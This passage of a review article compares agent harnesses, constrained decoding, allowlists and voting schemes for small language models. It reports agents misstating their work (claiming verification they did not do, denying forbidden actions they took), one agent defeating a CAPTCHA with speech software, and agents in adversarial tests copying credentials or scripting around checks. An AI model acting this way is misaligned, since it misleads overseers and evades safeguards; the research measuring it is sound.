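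The pattern reversed on two tests of more open-ended work, where only the stronger models consistently did better in OpenCode. In one test, the agent had to recreate a whole program from scratch. In the other, it had to do varied jobs that required an existing code repository. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine, which an elaborate harness can supply to a weak model, while open-ended work requires the model to decide how to use what the harness offers.

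Adding parts to a harness can also lower an agent's performance. When Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, specialised helper agents raised the score on the program-writing test by 5.9 and 4.5 points for two strong models. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.9 and 3.9 points, apparently because the agent lost details it needed later. Small models often have less room for text, so their harnesses may have to compress the history despite some loss.

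### Mingbird: two small models and two larger ones

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, tested models that can run on a laptop. They built a harness for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and compared it with OpenCode and two other open-source harnesses, goose and agent-mini. The small models were Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B, with a 12-billion and a 35-billion-parameter model as controls. (The largest uses only about 3 billion parameters at each step.)

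Each combination attempted 18 tasks once, on a Windows machine. The tasks included reviewing literature, fixing a bug and cleaning a dataset, and code scored the files that the agent left behind, with partial credit. These are the mean scores:

| Harness | 2B | 4B | 12B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| OpenCode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
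| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |

In Mingbird, moving from the smallest model to the largest adds only 0.12. In OpenCode it adds 0.88. Whether the model or the harness matters more therefore depends on which harness one starts from. (The 0.092 for agent-mini is a technical failure, since most of those runs ended within half a minute without producing anything.)

Mingbird's lead over the best of the other harnesses was 0.55 with the 2B model but only 0.07, 0.13 and 0.05 with the larger models. Only the lead with the 2B model remained statistically significant after Wang and Huang corrected for multiple comparisons. Mingbird also had a large lead in further tests. A second 2B model, from the Qwen family, scored 0.779 in Mingbird and at most 0.239 in the other harnesses. On 18 new tasks not used in Mingbird's development, Gemma 4 E2B scored 0.845 in Mingbird and 0.327 in goose.

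The 2B model failed in the other harnesses mostly because it stopped early. Of its 54 runs there, 31 scored zero and 53 ended within two minutes, although the agent had at least 90 minutes. Across all four models, OpenCode ended 21 of its 72 runs without a single tool call. Some of this may be due to compatibility problems between model and harness, since Wang and Huang did not first check that every model could call tools in every harness. But even if those 21 runs had received full marks, OpenCode's overall average would rise only to 0.762, below Mingbird's 0.886.

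Mingbird does several things that a large model can more often do for itself. It keeps the text that precedes the task under 800 tokens, because small models read slowly on a laptop and lose track of long inputs. In one measurement, the 2B model took 33.6 seconds per turn just to process the descriptions of 256 tools. Mingbird also counts repeated tool calls, first sending a reminder and eventually disabling the tool.

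Most importantly, when the model reports that it has finished, Mingbird's code checks for missing files, failing tests and incomplete plan items. If it finds any, the harness rejects the claim and tells the model what to do next. This happened in 40 of Mingbird's 72 runs, and in 20 of those the agent went on to produce all the required files.

Wang and Huang measured the value of these checks by switching them off, with three runs per task. Gemma 4 E2B scored 0.861 with everything on, 0.755 without the four main checks, and 0.710 without those checks or a reminder to update the to-do list. By a rough calculation across different tasks and versions, the checks and the reminder account for between an eighth and a half of Mingbird's lead at this model size.

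Simply asking the model to check its own work did not have this effect. When Wang and Huang added this instruction to every task, the 2B model's score fell from 0.845 to 0.801 in Mingbird and from 0.327 to 0.281 in goose, changes small enough to be noise. Larger models have the same weakness. In the Terminal-Bench runs, openJiuwen prompted Kimi K3 to recheck the requirements in 54 of 63 tasks, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues examined closely. Kimi failed 45 tasks, and in 35 of them it wrote in its final report that it had verified every requirement.

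A finish check can detect a missing file more easily than wrong contents. In one test, the 2B model had to find three error lines in a long output. Mingbird had cut off the part that contained them and prompted the model to save the output to a file and search it. The model did not do this and instead made up three plausible lines. Mingbird can also pass parts of a job to fresh copies of the model, but only if the model first writes a plan with separate items, which the 2B model never did in the test of this feature.

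The results are also fragile. On nine of the tasks, a later version of Mingbird scored 0.788 with the 2B model, down from 0.914. It also scored lower with the 4B model, though that drop could be due to chance. In one run, the 4B model alternated between loading two instruction files until it ran out of steps. The repetition counter missed this because no two calls in a row were identical.

Wang and Huang created most of these tasks themselves, so their results on *τ²-Bench*, the simulated customer-service test, are a useful check. Qwen3.5 4B completed 75.6 percent of the retail and airline tasks in Mingbird and 69.5 percent in the benchmark's own simple harness, a difference that was not statistically significant. A shop should therefore not expect its refund agent to gain as much from the harness as the 2B model did on the file tasks.

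### Why a fixed procedure outside the model can help

A harness helps partly because its code can check what is in a folder, while a model that declares a task finished may be wrong about what is there. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that a harness can help even when it adds no new information.

Their example amounts to finding a route on a map of one-way roads. Given a list of *N* towns and the roads between them, can one get from town *s* to town *t*? A harness can answer this with a very simple model:

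1. Write down *s* as the first town reached.
2. Take a town from the list and ask the model, for each other town, whether a road leads directly there.
3. Add every newly reached town to the list.
4. Repeat until *t* appears or no unexplored town remains.

The model looks up only one road at a time. For a map of *N* towns, the harness queries the model at most *N*² times, or 10,000 times for 100 towns, and its memory use grows in proportion to *N*. The harness always gets the right answer if the model looks up the roads correctly.

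Answering the whole question at once is harder because the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, while the route may have any number of steps. Gai and colleagues prove that no model with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can solve every such map at once, even if it first writes a short chain of reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

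The proof assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ is a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and it includes everything that such a model can compute. NL is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess, and route-finding is among the hardest of them.

The theorem does not apply to models that write long chains of reasoning. An agent could in principle carry out the whole search in its own text, although a small one may lose track of the search. The theorem also assumes perfect lookups and does not show how often real tasks resemble route-finding.

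Gai and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. The model alone solved about 31 percent of the problems. A harness that collected several attempts and had the model merge them, level by level, reached 43.6 percent with 85 model calls per problem. The researchers then trained the same model on records of these runs to do the whole procedure in one go, and it levelled off at about 36 percent. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way closed the gap with the harness.

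The same kind of harness did less for QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained intensively to write mathematical proofs. None of the versions with up to seven calls produced a clear gain, and a clear gain appeared only with many more calls. Whether a model counts as weak therefore depends on the task as well as on its number of parameters.

### Making up for weakness, or fading with strength

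One reading of these studies is that a small model in the right harness can replace a large one. The best evidence for this is Mingbird, whose 2B model scored higher than the 12B model did in any of the other harnesses. The other reading is that the benefit is temporary, because better models will learn to do what the harness now does for them. The shrinking gains on bug repair support this second reading, as does the small effect of most harness swaps in Liu and Han's study.

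Both readings can be true, since help that compensates for a weakness becomes less useful when the weakness disappears. Neither reading fits the results well on open-ended programming tasks, where stronger models gained more, or on *PolyWorkBench*, where Claude Opus was very sensitive to the harness.

Some harness features work whatever the model decides, such as a time limit on commands or a check for missing files. Others help only if the model chooses to use them well, such as helper agents or a planning tool. Weak models should benefit most from the first kind and strong models from the second. None of these studies tested this distinction directly, but it would explain why Mingbird's 2B model benefited from the finish checks but did not use the delegation feature. It also suggests that a harness for a small model should do as much as possible automatically. The Claude results probably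 have a different cause, such as how well a model's training matches a particular set of tools.

### Following a bank's rules in five harnesses

A safe agent must obey its rules as well as complete tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether the harness also affects how well an agent follows rules. In a simulated bank, four open models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 conversations. The agents had to follow a 40-section manual on matters such as refund limits, identity checks and suspicious transfers. Code scored a case as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

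In the pipeline harness, code first looked up all the relevant information, then the model returned a list of actions. The tool loop worked like the refund agent's loop, with the full manual in the model's input. The other three harnesses each changed one thing about this loop. One made the model search for the relevant rules, one added a long, harmless customer history, and one had a second copy of the model review every write call and every message before it took effect.

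| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Rules by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The Qwen model came first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the harness made no detectable difference. The ranking is uncertain because neighbouring scores are close and each combination handled each case only once. The test for whether the harness affected some models more than others also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Huyut cites an earlier study by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in safety scores, but that study used question-and-answer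 tests, in which the model takes no actions.

The reviewer had the clearest overall effect. It cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6 to 6.4 percent and did not make the agents refuse more legitimate requests, although it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. It did not help with the rule that customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. The agents handled these cases correctly about two thirds of the time with or without the reviewer, probably because it made the same errors as they did. Ordinary code can easily count days, so this rule should not have depended on a model.

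Someone reading the conversations would have missed some violations. In 26 percent of the violations, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action. Typically it processed a late withdrawal and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed. Huyut's scripted follow-up question may have encouraged this, so the rate could be lower in real conversations.

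### Help is different from a limit

Most of the studies above measure how much a harness helps an agent finish its work, and they provide little evidence about how well a harness can stop the agent from doing harm. In Huyut's bank, every write call that reached the tools succeeded, so only the reviewer, a model that could make mistakes, could block a forbidden action.

A harness that helps an agent finish its task can also make the agent less safe. In one task described by Li, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs off a website. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the CAPTCHA. Two of those harnesses then ended the run, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, sent the model an automatic message to continue with the original task. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software,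 solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task for full marks.

Mingbird includes limits meant to keep the agent inside its working folder and away from passwords and irreversible commands. Wang and Huang tested them with 44 adversarial cases per model. The agent caused forbidden effects in 3 cases with the 2B model and in 14 with the 4B model, perhaps because the 4B model was better at carrying out a harmful plan. In some of these cases the agent wrote a helper script that got around a check, copied credentials or deleted files outside its folder. An earlier version stopped more of the attempts, partly because of a faulty rule that also blocked legitimate commands. Correcting the rule let the agent do more of its work but also let more attacks through.

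## Narrowing what the model can output and decide

A harness can prevent some errors in tool calls by limiting what the model can write. The mildest limit fixes only the format of the call. Stricter ones restrict which tools the model can name, which orders it can pick and how many decisions it makes. Stricter limits make more errors impossible, but the agent can then handle fewer requests.

### Constrained decoding

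A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding adds a step before the pick. A programmer supplies a grammar or schema, which is a formal description of every permitted output. The software works out which tokens can come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. If *p*(*s*) is the model's probability for token *s*, and *V* is the set of legal tokens, the new probability of a legal token is

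$$p_C(s)=\frac{p(s)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{v\in V}p(v)$$

Suppose the schema for `pay_refund` requires an order number to be a W followed by seven digits. The model has written `W289044` so far, and for simplicity each token is one character. The model gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.5, the digit 7 a probability of 0.3, and a closing quotation mark a probability of 0.2. The quotation mark would end the number too early, so its probability is set to zero. *Z* is then 0.8, and the probabilities of the two digits rise to 0.625 and 0.375.

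The model can no longer output an order number that is too short. It can still output W2890447, which is somebody else's order, and it is now more likely to make this error. The schema contains no information about which order the customer meant. Likewise, if the tool took an amount, the schema would accept 540.40 in place of 54.04.

*Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that rescaling multiplies the probability of every legal token by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking. If the software always picks the most likely token and the unconstrained output was already legal, the constraint doesn't change the output. But the grammar has to cover every correct output. In that study of database queries, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters did better without the grammar because it left out some valid queries.

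### Effects on tool calls

Constrained decoding can help small models a great deal because so many of their tool calls are malformed. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. The table shows the percentage of correct calls.

| Model | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.1 | 32.8 |
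| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.6 | 86.4 |

The constrained 3B model beat the unconstrained 70B model, but when both were constrained, the 70B model was almost 9 points ahead. Every call the constrained models made matched its schema, so their remaining failures were missing calls or valid calls with the wrong tool or contents. These models date from 2024, and newer small models may gain less from the constraint.

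Small models also invent plausible names for tools that do not exist. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested two remedies on RoTBench, a benchmark with 568 tools. Forcing Qwen2.5-7B to output a real tool name raised its rate of correct choices from 49.5 to 78.1 percent. Renaming the tools to whatever the model tended to call them raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 58.1 to 68.6 percent. On whole retail tasks in *τ-bench*, renaming raised Llama's score only from 9.7 to 11.1 percent, which suggests that picking the right tool is a small part of completing those tasks.

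On a second test, MetaTool, forcing valid names gave mixed results. Part of the reason may be that a model must sometimes call nothing. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small models a request and ten tools, with "None" as an eleventh option. In half the cases none of the tools was suitable. These are the results in English, as percentages, some of them calculated from the reported differences:

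| Model | Correctly declined, free | Correctly declined, constrained | Right tool, free | Right tool, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

Under the constraint, all three models chose the right tool more often but correctly declined less often, even though the constraint always allowed them to answer "None". Most of the 4B model's large gain in tool choice came from cutting its answers off after the first line, which can be done without a grammar. In Korean, correct declines fell sharply for the 1.7B model and hardly changed for the other two. Lee concludes that the constraint made unreadable answers readable without improving the models' judgement.

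For the refund agent, a needless `pay_refund` call is worse than a missing one. If a customer writes only to say thank you, the agent should call no tool, so the shop should separately measure how often the agent correctly makes no call.

A schema can also block tool calls. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe an agent that stopped using its tools once its replies had to be in JSON, a common data format. Qwen models open a tool call with a marker that starts with an angle bracket, and a JSON reply can't start with one. Models in the study still filled in the required fields without calling the tools, sometimes with made-up search results. All of these models had at least 20 billion parameters, but the block comes from the software, so it would affect a small model too.

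Running the tools first and applying the schema only to the final reply solved the problem. *XGrammar-2* instead lets the model write freely until it opens a tool call, and only then enforces that tool's schema.

### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5 percent when the models answered freely, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and 55.7 percent when the decoder also enforced the format. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when only asked for a format. The paper warns against applying its results to tool calls.

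In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that constraining a model's output can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the constraint allows that answer and the prompt, the preceding reasoning and the expected format stay the same. At each step, the constraint divides the probability of the correct token by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is never more than 1. In their experiments, constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones when the prompt and format were the same.

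Other measurements indicate that the decoder causes the loss. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly on school mathematics problems, but enforcing it during decoding lowered them by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points with Llama-3.1-8B.

The most worrying result for agents is in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on booking meetings in a simulated calendar. The model got 91.5 percent of its calls correct when the prompt merely asked for JSON, but only 48.0 percent when the decoder enforced the schema. Every call was valid in both cases. In 102 of the 104 errors under the schema, only the duration was wrong, as when a request for a 30-minute meeting became a booking for 180 minutes.

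This is hard to reconcile with the proof, since masking alone can't change output that was already legal. The unconstrained calls may have broken a stricter rule in the decoding software, such as one on spacing or field order, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way. Whatever the cause, a shop should check the contents of its agent's calls with the constraint switched on, in the software it will use with real customers.

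It should also let the model reason before the constraint applies. In a smaller experiment by Ray, four small models gave correct answers 40.7 percent of the time when they reasoned first, compared with 26.8 percent when the schema applied from the start. The refund agent could write a few sentences about the complaint and then produce the call.

### From free text to fixed choices

A tool allowlist is a list of the tools an agent may call. If the code that runs the calls enforces the list, the agent can't use any other tool, whatever the model writes. The list can also change during a task. The shop could offer only `look_up_order` at first and add `pay_refund` once the agent has found a delivered order. The agent can still misuse any tool on the list, and a very general tool, such as a command line, lets it do almost everything the list was meant to prevent.

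The arguments can come from a list too. Code could fetch the customer's last three orders and have the model answer 1, 2, 3 or "none". The model then can't invent an order number. It also can't choose another customer's order, provided the code has identified the customer correctly; a forged sender address would produce the wrong list. The model can still pick the wrong order from the list. CapLite, a defence against prompt injection covered later, also restricts the model to listed candidates.

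Restricting the answer this way can make the model more accurate as well as safer. Nguyen and colleagues gave models a puzzle whose answer had a known number of letters. Ruling out answers of any other length improved accuracy more consistently than enforcing the format alone, with gains of up to 17.4 points.

Some arguments don't need a model. For example, the refund should go to the card that paid for the order, so code can fill in the card.

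A fixed workflow restricts the model most, because code also decides the sequence of steps. In the refund workflow described earlier, the model picks an order and one of five complaint categories, and code does everything else. With three candidate orders, the model has 16 possible outputs (15 combinations plus "none"), and a programmer can check them all by hand. If the code is correct, the agent can't pay before looking up the order, pay twice or skip a required confirmation. The worst it can do is refund one of the customer's own orders to the original card when no refund is due.

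That can still cost the shop money. A customer who has changed their mind may falsely say the bottle is leaking, and the model cannot inspect it. The workflow also fails on requests its designer did not foresee.

It's less clear how much a fixed order improves accuracy. In Huyut's simulated bank, having code look everything up first helped only slightly, but the model still chose the actions.

### EffGen

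EffGen is an open-source framework for running agents on small models. Unlike the methods above, it mainly narrows what the model has to read and do at one time. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe three main parts:

- Fixed rules shorten the prompt, for example by replacing "in order to" with "to" and splitting long sentences.
- A formula rates each task from 0 to 10 before work starts, using its length, the number of separate requirements, the range of subjects, the tools it seems to need and keywords such as "compare". At 7 or above, the model splits the task into smaller ones.
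- A memory system summarises old messages and retrieves relevant ones.

Across 13 tests, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.4 percent in the EffGen framework, 34.3 percent on its own and 33.6 percent in the best of three other frameworks. With 32 billion parameters, it averaged 71.0 percent in EffGen, 58.3 percent on its own and 65.0 percent in the best of the other three. Without EffGen's prompt shortening, the smallest model scored 11.2 points lower and the largest 2.4 points lower. Without the difficulty rating, they scored 3.6 and 7.9 points lower.

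Little of the gain comes from access to tools. On a test of factual questions, the 1.5B model scored 4 percent alone, 8 percent with a search tool and 40 percent with the same tool in EffGen. On some tests, though, the gains come from very few questions. The scores on GAIA, the test for general assistants, are all multiples of 1/32, so the smallest model's rise from 3.1 to 9.4 percent probably means it answered three questions correctly instead of one.

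EffGen includes tool allowlists, filters for prompt injection and an isolated environment for running code, but its main results cover accuracy, speed and memory use, not how well these limits work. EffGen also shortens prompts, which could weaken a rule. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, it cuts off prompts that are still longer than 1,024 tokens after shortening. A refund rule near the end of a long handbook might never reach the model, which is a good reason to enforce it in code.

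### Training a model for one job

A shop can also fine-tune a small model, which means training it further on examples of a single job, such as a few thousand customer e-mails paired with the correct complaint category. This makes the right outputs more likely but, unlike a schema or an allowlist, doesn't make any output impossible.

Lee, Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,500 examples from MetaTool. Its accuracy at choosing a tool to suit a particular kind of user rose from 71.1 to 77.6 percent. On RoTBench, which has different tools, it rose from 58.1 to 61.0 percent. Doubling the training data lowered the RoTBench score to 59.1 percent. The team suggests that more specialised training transfers less well to new tools, but the drop amounts to two of the 105 test cases.

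Harmless training can also make an agent more dangerous. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on ordinary web tasks, then tested them on both harmless and harmful tasks. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
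| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |

All three completed far more harmful tasks, but only Llama refused fewer of them. The other two probably became more dangerous because they got better at using websites. But after training on programming tasks, all three refused fewer harmful requests, as did two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five models date from 2024, and such training may affect newer ones more or less.

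The simplest remedy Hahm and colleagues tried was to start every response with "I can't" and let the model continue. The trained Llama model then refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. Their main method, PING, searches for a better opening. A larger model proposes candidates, and the software keeps those that lead to the most refusals of harmful tasks and the most completions of harmless ones. On average, PING raised refusals by 68.3 points on harmful web tasks and 44.6 on harmful programming tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8 points. It also did better than adding safety instructions or worked examples to the prompt. Nawal and colleagues instead trained models on refusals, but some of the models stopped using tools for legitimate requests.

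A refusal usually starts in a recognisable way. Before the extra training, every refusal by Llama on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". A schema that requires the response to start with a curly bracket prevents that opening, so a shop that combines fine-tuning with constrained decoding should include "refuse" among the allowed values. This option matters more for a model that controls a web browser than for one that only sorts complaints into five categories.

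## Splitting the work into small steps and voting on each

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a four-step refund without a mistake 96 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about 0.004 percent of the time.

Longer tasks also go worse in practice. Across the 24 models in *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of tool use, the success rate was 39 percent on tasks that needed one or two tools, 23 percent with three or four, and 13 percent with five or more. (If every tool carried the same independent risk, the decline would be steeper, so the failures probably cluster in particular tasks and models.)

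Restricting a model's outputs makes some errors impossible, but the model can still pick the wrong option from a short list. A harness can catch some of these errors by having the model answer each step several times and comparing the answers.

### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a harness called MAKER, which works as follows:

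1. Each model call handles a single step. It receives the instructions and the current state of the task, but almost none of the history.
2. The harness repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
3. If an answer is too long or badly formatted, the harness discards it and asks again.

Suppose the refund agent has to sort a complaint into a category, with *k* = 2. If the first two calls both output "leaking", "leaking" wins. If the second outputs "wrong item" instead, the score is 1 to 1, and "leaking" needs the next two votes to win.

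To work out how reliable this is, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins a vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*), and the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

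$$P=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The table gives the results for *p* = 0.99.

| Lead required (*k*) | Calls per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1.0 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 90% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99.999% | 99% |

With about three calls per step, a 1,000-step task goes from almost certain to fail to almost certain to succeed. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the odds of a wrong result by 99, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger. In general, the required lead, *k*, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

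Voting is cheap only because the steps are small. If each call had to produce many steps, two calls would rarely give exactly the same answer. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with *p* = 0.99 and the same *k*, the whole task would cost 2.7 times as much with 100 steps per call as with one, and about 150 times as much with 500.

### A million moves without an error

The team tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the lab behind MAKER, cites tests by Apple in which the reasoning models of the time had to write out the whole solution and failed completely beyond about eight disks.

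Each call in MAKER received the previous move, the positions of the disks and a recipe for choosing the next move. The recipe was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model had to output the next move and the resulting positions, and the harness passed both to the next call.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps and estimated what the whole puzzle would cost with each. The expected cost is roughly

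$$\text{cost}\approx\frac{c\,s\,k}{v(2p-1)}$$

where *c* is the price of one call and *v* is the share of answers that the harness does not discard. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. The cost rises in direct proportion to the price of a call, while a moderately higher error rate adds only a vote or two per step. Even a perfect model would need one call per step, so it would lose to a cheap model if its call cost more than three or four of the cheap ones. The model with the lowest price per token, gpt-4.1-nano, was not the best choice either, presumably because it needed more votes.

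With gpt-4.1-mini and *k* = 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The team wanted to test whether model calls could be made reliable enough for such a long task, and acknowledges that a short program can solve the same puzzle.

The experiment provides limited evidence about small models. OpenAI has not published the size of gpt-4.1-mini, and the cheapest option overall, gpt-oss-20B, has twice the usual parameter limit for a small model. The formula applies to models of any size, but using it for a laptop model requires first measuring that model's error rate on the task.

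### Discarding suspect answers

Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model found three moves it considered legal, when under the recipe there should have been exactly one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the length limit. MAKER discarded every answer over 750 tokens.

Answers this long were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but doing so mattered because errors clustered in particular steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. They were both wrong on many more steps when the harness accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. The number fell when a strict check rejected badly formatted answers and positions in which a disk was missing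 or appeared twice.

Constrained decoding removes a useful warning here, because bad formatting can be a sign that the model is confused. The harness can still discard answers whose reasoning runs too long, or check the contents of answers in code.

One step needed 18 votes. The model often misread which end of a list was the top of a peg, and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The right answer won partly by luck, because some of these wrong answers also gave different resulting positions. MAKER counts only exact matches, so this split the votes for the same wrong move.

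### When a wrong answer is the most likely one

Voting finds the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. If the model chooses between one right answer and one wrong one, and is right 60 percent of the time, reaching 99 percent reliability requires a lead of 12 votes, which takes about 59 calls. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, requiring a lead of 3 votes lowers accuracy to 23 percent, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

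A model with high average accuracy can still give a particular wrong answer more often than the right one on some steps. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time overall, but each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of these. A 1,000-step task then has only a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, however many votes the harness collects.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of *n* pieces have to swap places. It used one call per step and the same voting rule with *k* = 3, but did not discard suspect answers as MAKER did. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 percent of runs with *n* = 11, 16 percent with *n* = 12 and none with *n* = 13. The puzzle takes only 195 moves with *n* = 13, compared with a million in the Hanoi run. On most steps o4-mini made almost no errors, but on a few it was wrong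 more than half the time.

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every run at *n* = 14, none at *n* = 15 and 96 percent at *n* = 16, so length was not the main problem. One bad step at *n* = 15 is enough to explain the failures there.

In most of its errors, o4-mini chose the right move but left out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé deliberately gave the models no tools, but in a real agent, code should update the board. Many hard steps may disappear if the model makes only the decisions that code can't.

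The paper's remedy, LEAD, has the model look ahead when the votes on a step disagree. The model writes out the next eight steps from the current position and from the one before it, and the harness takes a new vote on the disputed step using these longer answers. This raised o4-mini's success at *n* = 13 from zero to 76 percent, but used almost five times as many tokens as plain voting. LEAD does not look ahead when the first votes all agree, so it can still miss an error that the model makes every time.

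Hard questions outside puzzles cause the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from gpt-4.1-mini, the model that solved the Hanoi puzzle. The questions were graduate-level science questions with four options, and the majority answer was right only 51 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the set-up. Even when at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, the majority was wrong in 28 to 43 percent of cases. Answers from the larger gpt-4.1 agreed more often but were no more accurate, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 48 percent of the time.

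### Errors that different models share

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different steps of the checkers puzzle, which suggests having several models vote on each step. But different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

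The effect on a vote can be large. If *n* models have an average correlation φ between their errors, the vote is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent votes would have given 99.99 percent. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the people often disagreed.

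A majority vote can also override correct answers from the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

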